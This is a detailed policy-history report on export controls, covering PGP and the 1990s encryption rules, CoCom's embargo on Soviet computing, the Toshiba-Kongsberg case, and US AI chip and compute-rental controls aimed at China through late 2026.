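In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave friends a free program for encrypting email, called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. One friend posted it to Usenet, an international network of discussion groups, with the label "US only". The label was only advisory, but Zimmermann (2001) admits in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he thought it would control where the program went.

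Federal investigators spent three years on the case and closed it in January 1996 without giving a reason. Zimmermann's lawyer suggested that the government might have feared losing (Dubois 1996, *News Release*). A court could have found that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law itself was unconstitutional. The investigation had given PGP much free publicity.

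Zimmermann also found a gap in the rules. The State Department had already let one book of encryption code leave the country, so in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's code as a book that people could scan back into a computer. Zimmermann's *Author's preface to the book* (1995) notes that officials would have found it politically difficult to ban the export of something from a public library. In 1997 activists took a later version to Norway. It filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, and about 80 volunteers corrected the scanning errors, according to *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997). But the State Department refused to let another programmer, Philip Karn, export a diskette of code that was already on sale in a book.

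The NSA seems to have worried that people would learn from the code as well as use it. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, reports that Robert Morris, a retired NSA scientist, said in 2004 that the agency had feared the code would show many people how to write strong encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, who devised an encryption method as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his code online. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the Constitution, and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. An appeals court agreed in May 1999. It then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing and had the case declared moot. Judges in two other cases, including Karn's, had ruled for the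 government. The Supreme Court never decided the question, as with The Progressive.

### Clipper and the retreat

The Clinton administration also tried to make strong encryption acceptable to the NSA and the police. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts. The government adopted Clipper for its own sensitive calls in 1994, but hardly anyone else wanted a telephone whose key the government held.

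Later proposals let private companies hold the spare keys, an arrangement officials called key recovery. In December 1996 the administration moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, and could export products of any strength that already had key recovery. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, wanted to require key recovery inside the United States as well, but Vice President Al Gore said this was only the FBI's view. In September 1998, two months after the EFF broke DES, the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit exports, but by then customers expected 128-bit encryption.

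They could also buy it from other countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. Brokat, a German company, started out by selling banks stronger encryption than American browsers could offer, and went on to win half of Europe's internet banking market.

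An industry coalition that opposed the controls had paid for part of the survey. The survey also counted products, not the people who used them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, defenders of the controls said that few people used the products and that some were weaker than advertised. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, complained that officials had first denied that foreign products existed and then, when surveys found hundreds, called them no good. But a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated the world market, so the controls could affect what most people used.

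By 1999 a bill to relax the controls had 257 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, more than half its members. The administration gave way that September, which let it keep the power to write the rules. From January 2000 companies could export mass-market products with keys of any length after a technical review, except to seven countries that the US government accused of sponsoring terrorism. Officials kept control of sales to many foreign governments and of equipment that protected large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. Freely published source code no longer needed a licence. After the attacks of September 2001 one senator called for new controls but gave up within weeks for lack of support, according to Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*.

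### What the controls bought

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed because encryption spread through academic papers and free software. But Diffie and Landau conclude that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years, and that it also held back encryption inside the United States.

Their explanation starts with the economics of software. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for Americans cost money and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was worse. Security is also hard to add to a finished product. Many companies therefore gave everyone the exportable version. Netscape made a 128-bit browser for Americans, but many of them used the 40-bit one because it was easier to get.

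Both verdicts are partly right, because they concern different users. A foreign government or a drug cartel that wanted strong encryption could get it throughout the 1990s. People who relied on whatever came with their browser mostly could not, and their traffic made bulk interception possible. For web browsers the delay was about five years, from the mid-1990s to 2000. It is harder to say how far the controls held back encryption elsewhere, since it was also costly and difficult to build into communication systems, as Diffie and Landau acknowledge. Even with the controls gone, it took until 2017 for half of the pages that Firefox users loaded to be encrypted, according to Mozilla, the browser's maker.

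The controls also did harm that nobody noticed for years. To communicate with customers abroad, web servers had to support weak "export" modes, which used 512-bit public keys, and many software makers left these modes in place after 2000. An attacker can break a public key with mathematical shortcuts, so 512 bits gives far less protection than it would if the attacker had to try every possibility.

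In March 2015 researchers in France, Spain and the United States disclosed a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection could request a server's old export-grade key, and a bug made many browsers, including Apple's, accept it. Breaking such a key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the encrypted websites that browsers trusted still offered export-grade keys. Two months later many of the same researchers published Logjam, a similar attack on a different way of agreeing keys. It exploited a flaw in the internet standard itself, and about 8 per cent of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Both attacks could expose Americans, whom the export rules were never meant to restrict.

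### The control on intrusion software

Governments tried to control software exports again in December 2013, this time to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 41-country successor to the West's Cold War export-control committee, agreed to require export licences for tools that create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a device's defences to take data or change how it runs. The requirement also covered the technical knowledge needed to develop such programs.

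Security researchers objected that they needed the same knowledge for defence. To get a flaw fixed, a researcher often has to show the software's maker, who may be in another country, how an attacker could use it. When the Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of licences. The United States withdrew the proposal and renegotiated with its partners, and in December 2017 they agreed to exempt the exchange of information to report flaws or respond to attacks. The American rule took effect only in 2022.

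In Europe the control did reach some of its intended targets. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company. A government can regulate such a company much more easily than a description of a software flaw, because the company has an address, a sales staff and customers who depend on its updates.

### Code, weights and chips

AI training code and model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, and as hard to recall once published. But Bernstein's legal argument may not carry over to weights, because it relied on the fact that programmers read source code to learn from one another, and nobody reads weights that way. Printing the weights in a book to export them would not work either. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 billion pages at a thousand to a page.

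American AI companies also sell the same product at home and abroad, as software companies did in the 1990s. When the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, Americans lost access too. The French president then warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. That worry should help foreign suppliers, much as the 40-bit limit helped Brokat.

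A leak does less lasting damage to a denial policy in AI than it did in encryption. PGP gave its users all the secrecy they needed, and it would have stayed nearly as useful even if a better program had come out the following year. A copied AI model falls behind as developers release stronger ones, so a rival that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep copying or learn to build its own.

Frontier AI also needs specialised hardware, which PGP did not. Zimmermann wrote PGP without funding, missing five mortgage payments, and it ran on computers that people already owned in 1991. A frontier developer needs thousands of specialised chips, which a buyer abroad cannot download.

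## Computers and chips for the Soviet bloc: CoCom, 1949 to 1994

Western governments spent more than four decades trying to keep advanced computers and chipmaking machines out of the Soviet bloc. In November 1949 the United States and six European allies agreed to form the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in January 1950. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey by 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the membership to 17.

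CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that CoCom's founders ever put their agreement in writing. At first the allies cooperated largely because they depended on American money. American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion in 1949, over three times the value of the region's trade with the East, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. A 1951 American law, the Battle Act, threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but Washington never carried out the threat.

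### Lists, exceptions and quarrels

CoCom kept one list of arms, one of nuclear goods and one of industrial goods with possible military uses. Governments argued mostly about the industrial list. The number of embargoed items on it rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 during the Korean War, fell to 118 in 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976. Other industrial goods could be sold to the Soviet bloc in limited quantities, or on condition that the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them.

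A government whose companies wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask for an exception, and every member had to agree. They nearly always did. In 1977 the committee refused 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. The United States also made the most requests, almost 40 per cent of that year's total, because American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers of computers. Computers made up 63 per cent of the exceptions by value. A member could legally go ahead with a sale after a refusal, but this happened only about a dozen times in 30 years. More often, governments avoided submitting awkward sales to the committee.

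The allies accepted the ban on arms but resented how the United States handled everything else. The rules called for a decision within 18 days, but American officials, who had to consult several departments, regularly took much longer. The United States also required foreign companies to get an American licence before reselling American goods to a third country. In July 1978 President Carter stopped the American company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He changed his mind the following April, but a French firm got the contract. French officials suspected that members vetoed one another's sales until their own companies could make the same product. American executives thought the allies were lax, and often cited France's sale of semiconductor technology to Poland.

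### Copying IBM

In 1951 Soviet engineers finished the first computer in continental Europe that stored its program in memory, two years after a British team had built one. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, blames much of the later lag on Soviet choices. Planners and generals saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation and did not press for the kind of machines American companies were selling to offices. The main Soviet military computer got transistors only in late 1964, six years after the first large American commercial machine to use them. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of that computer and its predecessor over about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

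In the late 1960s the Soviet leadership decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers that all ran the same programs. A customer could move to a bigger machine without rewriting any software. The Soviet Union and five East European countries set out to build their own family, called Ryad, most of which would run IBM's software. They copied the set of instructions that IBM's computers obeyed, but built the machines from their own components instead of reproducing IBM's circuits. Production began in 1972, about seven years after IBM's.

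An embargo on computers did little to stop this kind of copying. IBM had thousands of customers around the world, and some East European countries had legally bought small and medium System/360 machines along with the software. Goodman saw no effective way to deny the Soviet bloc the programs or the manuals. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), IBM's technical information helped the Ryad designers more than the IBM machines they obtained did.

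Copying reduced the risk of backing a bad design, but it meant Soviet designers had to wait for IBM. The CIA estimated that they were about seven years behind in the mid-1970s. It expected the gap to widen, so that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

### The Farewell documents

Chips were harder to copy than instruction sets, because making them required precise equipment that Soviet industry could not build well. Smugglers supplied some of it. Between 1978 and 1983 Richard Mueller, a West German who at one point had more than 75 companies, delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth many millions of dollars. In 1983 he tried to send seven American VAX computers, useful for designing chips, to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized most of the equipment, but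 some got through.

Western governments learned the scale of this effort in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. He handed over some 4,000 documents on Directorate T, the KGB unit that had collected Western science and technology since 1970. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Weiss draws on his time on the US National Security Council staff to describe the unit's methods. Intelligence officers joined Soviet trade and scientific delegations, and one visitor to Boeing put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

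The documents show Soviet ministries ordering Western technology much as they ordered other supplies. A panel of American experts reported in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) that the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests, about half the total, from 1976 to 1980. Weiss gives a higher success rate, two-thirds to three-quarters. The Soviets estimated that about 70 per cent of what they obtained was under Western export controls. The panel warned that officials might have exaggerated their success to please their superiors. Even so, the figures suggest that a determined buyer could usually get a sample or a document. Western intelligence believed the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for smuggled goods.

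Soviet agencies also hindered one another by competing for the same equipment. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* cites Soviet archives showing that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer.

The CIA knew from Vetrov's list what the KGB still wanted, and could arrange for the KGB to receive faulty versions. Weiss proposed the scheme in January 1982 and reports that doctored chips went into Soviet military equipment. He calls it a great success, but he was assessing his own proposal. Western governments also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, which broke up the KGB's technology collection in Europe. Soviet authorities executed Vetrov in 1983.

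### Embargo or central planning?

In 1977 the United States blocked the sale of a $13 million supercomputer, the Cyber 76, which the Soviet Union had been trying to buy for three years. Time reported that year that Western experts put Soviet computing three to ten years behind. Other estimates of the lag are not directly comparable because they cover different machines and skills, but the estimates for computers tend to increase over time.

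| Date | What was compared | Soviet lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | First stored-program computer | 2 years | Goodman |
| 1964 | First large transistor computers | 6 years | Goodman |
| Mid-1970s | General-purpose computers | About 7 years | CIA |
| 1977 | Computers of various kinds | 3 to 10 years | Time |
| 1987 | Most dual-use technology | 5 to 10 years | National Academies |
| Late 1980s | General-purpose computers (1980 forecast) | About 15 years | CIA |
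| Late Soviet period | Computers and microelectronics | 15 years | Gorbachev's science adviser, quoted by Weiss |

The embargo probably had its largest effect on supercomputers. In 1974 President Nixon allowed exports of somewhat more powerful computers to the Soviet bloc but barred the largest, which could be used to design nuclear weapons and break codes. Roald Sagdeev, who advised Mikhail Gorbachev on science, later called the lack of a Soviet-made supercomputer the most striking sign of backwardness. Supercomputers were expensive and few, so sellers could keep track of them. The National Academies panel thought a complete embargo was possible only for goods of that kind.

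For ordinary computers, the Soviet bloc had IBM's instructions and software, yet it took as long to build its machines as IBM had taken to create the originals. Goodman attributed this to central planning. A factory manager's most important target might be the number of processors made, so printers, disk drives and repairs got less attention. Customers had to maintain their own machines, and altered them until two computers of the same model could no longer share programs. The Soviet government also restricted its scientists' travel, which cut them off from the people who could have taught them most. East Germany and Hungary faced the same embargo and also had planned economies, but Goodman thought some of these smaller countries might have been ahead of the Soviet Union for their size, perhaps because their engineers had more contact with the West.

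Central planning and the embargo also made each other's effects worse. A smuggled computer came without the manufacturer's engineers, training or reliable spare parts, which a Soviet factory needed more than a Western one did. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a 1981 RAND report, argues that imported technology matters in the long run only if the buyer can absorb it, spread it beyond a few showcase sites and improve on it. The Soviet system was bad at all three. Central planning therefore seems to explain most of the lag in everyday computing, and the embargo a larger part of the lag in supercomputers and chip-making. Nobody has found a convincing way to estimate how many years of the lag each caused.

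### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, and a badly shaped propeller is noisy. Cutting a large, quiet propeller requires a computer-controlled machine that can move its tool in several directions at once. CoCom banned the sale of such machines to the Soviet Union, but between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, supplied eight of them to a Leningrad shipyard. The most advanced worked along nine axes. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that guided the machines.

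Most smugglers sent goods through third countries, but these companies shipped directly and lied on the forms. Japan's trade ministry licensed the machines as a simpler model that CoCom did not restrict. The Norwegian forms described the machines' controllers as parts for a civilian plant. According to Galeev and Sastry, the suppliers kept adjusting the software at the Soviet site until 1984. In December 1985 Hitori Kumagai, a former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal, wrote to CoCom about it. The Japanese ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The case became public only in 1987, after American officials pressed the Japanese and Norwegian governments.

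American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to hear. Soviet submarines did become quieter in the 1980s, but they had started to in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, had meanwhile been selling the Soviet Union secrets that showed how easily the US Navy could track Soviet submarines. The machines probably let the shipyard make good propellers faster and more consistently, but it is hard to say how much quieter they made the submarines.

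Several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from the companies. Toshiba's chairman and president both resigned in July 1987. The law that Congress passed in 1988 was narrower, after Toshiba's American customers had lobbied against a general ban. For three years it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm, and stopped the US government from buying from either parent company. It was not the complete ban on Toshiba products that Galeev and Sastry describe. In Japan, parliament increased the penalties for illegal exports in September 1987, and in March 1988 a court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, about $16,000, and gave two employees suspended sentences.

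Trade rivalry with Japan explains some of the anger. The Norwegian police investigation also found that a French company, Forest-Liné, had sold the Soviet Union tens of millions of dollars' worth of machines for making aircraft bodies and jet-engine blades. French authorities arrested four of its executives, but Congress showed much less interest.

### What the controls cost American firms

A National Academies panel chaired by Lew Allen, a former head of the US Air Force, published *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* in January 1987, a few months before the Toshiba scandal. The panel accepted that the United States needed controls. It found that controls raised the cost of Soviet technology collection but seldom stopped it, and that the United States applied its own much too widely. About 40 per cent of American manufactured exports needed some kind of special licence,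 and nine in ten licence applications were for sales to non-communist countries.

*Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, which the consultant William Finan prepared for the panel, put the cost to the American economy at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs for 1985. Lost sales to other Western countries accounted for some $5.9 billion, and lost sales to the East for only $1.4 billion. Most of the rest was paperwork, refused licences, lost profits and reduced research. Finan mainly compared the existing system with one in which every CoCom member applied the same rules, so his figure measures the cost of American strictness rather than of the embargo as a whole.

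Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who oversaw export controls, denounced the report and the panel that wrote it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The Pentagon had estimated in 1985 that granting 79 refused applications would have saved the Soviet Union $500 million to $1 billion a year. The panel was not convinced, because the Pentagon had assumed that a refused buyer could not get the goods elsewhere and had not checked whether Soviet industry could have used them.

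Finan's estimate has a weakness too, because lost sales usually exceed the real loss to an economy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* (2000) points out. Its own range for the yearly cost runs from $500 million to $14 billion. But a second panel agreed with the first about the source of the harm. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) attributes it almost entirely to controls that the United States applied alone.

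### Speed limits that ordinary computers overtook

CoCom and its members defined a restricted computer largely by its performance. Chips got faster every year, so ordinary office computers soon exceeded limits that had been set for strategic machines. Officials then had to raise the limits or control goods that anyone could buy.

By the mid-1980s, the controls often caught goods that were widely available. One American company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 scientific instrument to a medical institute in Eastern Europe. The instrument was not on the control list, but its processors and 30-megabyte disk drives were, even though factories in several countries made such parts by the million. While the company waited, a German competitor sold several similar instruments to the Soviet bloc. An American customs officer stationed abroad told a National Academies panel, "We spend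 most of our time chasing after PCs."

In July 1989 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on a common type of personal computer over the Pentagon's objections, because companies in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere were already making copies. CoCom members raised their computer limits substantially the next year. In the early 1990s they adopted a new measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), but the limits set in MTOPS went out of date just as quickly. From 1996 an American company could sell a civilian customer in Russia or China a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. By January 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times as high.

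Congress made the problem worse in 1997 by requiring companies to notify the government before they sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any of about 50 countries. Two years later Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, passed that figure. President Clinton had already announced a higher limit, but the law delayed it by six months.

In 1995 Goodman and two colleagues advised the government to set its export limit above the most powerful computer that was so cheap, small and widely sold that nobody could keep track of it. Controls could no longer block an important military use that needed less power than that. Buyers could also connect many permitted machines to do the work of a forbidden one, a problem that also affects today's limits on AI chips.

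### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed. In June 1990 its members dropped 30 of the 116 categories on the industrial list, and by 1992 they were inviting former Soviet republics to cooperate. They closed the committee on 31 March 1994 and kept their national controls while they negotiated a successor. Russia wanted to join the successor, but the United States insisted that it first stop selling arms to Iran.

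The new body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is named after the Dutch town where 28 countries agreed on it in December 1995. It began work in July 1996 with 33 members, including Russia and several former Soviet allies, and now has 42. China has never joined. Members keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods but name no target country, and each government decides for itself what to license. Any CoCom member could veto another's sale of an embargoed item in advance, whereas a Wassenaar member that approves a sensitive dual-use sale that another has refused only has to tell the others within 60 days.

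Any member can still veto changes to the lists. Russia has blocked many proposed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Governments that want new controls have increasingly adopted them through their own laws, as Japan and the Netherlands did for chip-making machines in 2023.

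## AI chips for China: the controls since 2022

The United States has controlled sales of AI chips to China mainly under its own law, without waiting for Wassenaar's members to agree. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published rules meant to keep China from buying the best AI chips and from making its own. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that critics misjudge these rules if they look only at China's chip industry, because the aim is a gap in compute between the two countries. The United States also tries to widen that gap by building more at home. On this view, it can tolerate some leakage as long as China's total compute stays far below its own.

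### Where the supply chain is narrow

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines can print very fine circuits because their light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres. ASML has never shipped one to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld the licence since 2019. Chinese factories own many of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, which use 193-nanometre light. A factory can print finer circuits with these by exposing each layer several times, but the extra steps take time and spoil more chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes AI chips for Huawei this way, using a generation of technology that TSMC brought into mass production in 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, attributes SMIC's failure to advance beyond that generation to the equipment controls.

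Chipmaking takes hundreds of other steps. Most of the best machines for depositing thin films, etching them and checking the results come from three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The October 2022 rules stopped American companies from equipping Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. Chinese factories bought large amounts of equipment before the Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 took effect, and kept buying what the rules still allowed. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

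AI processors need a fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips with thousands of connections to the processor. Its three main makers could sell it to China until BIS restricted those sales in December 2024. By then, Chinese companies had built up large stocks.

Chip design is harder to control because China has capable designers, so the United States has concentrated on denying them a manufacturer. A 2020 rule cut Huawei off from TSMC, but in 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a processor that TSMC had made. TSMC had been producing a matching design for Sophgo, a Chinese company that denies any business with Huawei. Analysts estimate that Huawei obtained two to three million processors through intermediaries. In January 2025 BIS told chipmakers to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they could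 show otherwise or the designer was approved. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways to overcome that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### How the rules score a chip

The original 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as its A100 and H100 at AI calculations but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

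In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed and adopted a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, over three times the limit. With 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, which gives the same score.

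BIS also added a test of density, the score divided by the processor's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from splitting a fast chip into several slower ones. Nvidia designed the H20 to pass both tests. Its score is 296 × 8, or 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls begins. Its processor covers about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with that score would have been controlled.

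| Nvidia chip | Trillion 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | Restricted |

TPP does not account for memory, so the H20 was more useful than its score suggests. When a model generates an answer, the processor often spends more time waiting for data than calculating, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Nvidia designed products to fit the new limits, whereas ordinary computers had outgrown CoCom's speed limits by accident. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticizes American officials for taking months to act on chips of this kind despite warnings.

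The 2023 rules also required licences for exports to many more countries and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. BIS added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American technology, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records.

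### The diffusion rule

By the end of 2024 American officials were worried about chips reaching China through other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered model weights. The rule sorted countries into three groups for chip exports. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Most other countries would have had a national quota of roughly 50,000 H100s over three years, with larger amounts for data-centre operators that met American security standards.

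Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that, besides curbing smuggling, the administration wanted the quotas to keep the training of large models in the United States and trusted countries, and to make other countries depend on American technology before China could offer an alternative. The big American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the rule might backfire by pushing countries such as India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates towards Chinese suppliers. Malaysia had been on track to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026.

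The Trump administration dropped the rule days before companies had to comply with most of it, but did not formally repeal it for another eighteen months. In the meantime, it was uncertain which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) describes one result, a possible gap that let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that these purchases had needed a licence since November 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). It is unclear how many chips the subsidiaries had bought by then.

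### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped sales. China had already imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The administration reversed the decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president directly. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip, and it later restricted imports.

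President Trump went further on 8 December 2025 by announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. The United States would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had applied a presumption of denial to such licence applications, but would now review them case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 TPP and had memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, but the Blackwell B200 exceeds the first, at 36,000 TPP. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the seller must also certify that American customers have enough chips, arrange for the exported chips to be tested in the United States, and check who will use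 them, including remotely.

The value of this concession to China depends on what the chips are used for. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated before the decision that Blackwell chips and H200s give similar value for money on many inference tasks, but that Blackwell chips give about 1.5 times as much in training. On that estimate, a Chinese developer with enough H200s could build a training cluster as capable as an American one for about 50 per cent more, and the Chinese government could cover some of the extra cost.

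However, a licence does not guarantee that the chips will be delivered. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told their agents not to let the H200 in, though Beijing later gave some companies conditional approval to buy it. Epoch AI wrote in April that the effect of the looser rules on legal shipments was still uncertain.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could usually rent one in another country and use it over the internet. American rules generally allowed this if the customer was not under sanctions and did not plan a forbidden use. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips, costing over $2.5 billion, were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), the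 Journal also estimated that Chinese companies rented up to a quarter of their computing power.

Under the rule that BIS released on 15 November 2026, which took effect four days later, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that qualifies for an exemption. Anyone supplying chips to a data centre anywhere in the world also needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. This requirement also covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later decides to serve Chinese ones.

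BIS set the threshold for significant compute at a combined score of 12 million TPP. About 330 B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, would reach it, as would about 760 H100s. ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia would be about a hundred times the threshold. BIS counts data centres that work together as one system, so operators cannot stay under the threshold by dividing chips among them. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training a large model, which needs fast links between chips, but good enough for running one for many users.

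Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, or risk losing access to future exports. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's statements about whether the data centres' past business was legal "contestable", so the rule may face a challenge. The administration was also divided. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted.

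### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and about a third of the compute in China.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, one based on diversion and the other on resale. To estimate diversion, meaning chips that leave legitimate supply chains for China, it collected a dozen alleged cases from indictments and press investigations. These add up to roughly 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowered this figure for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. To estimate resale, it started with the dozens of Chinese dealers that reporters had found, some selling a few dozen chips a month and others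 thousands at a time. It multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters find between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips, with 25 per cent as its central guess, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk fall in the same range, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS.

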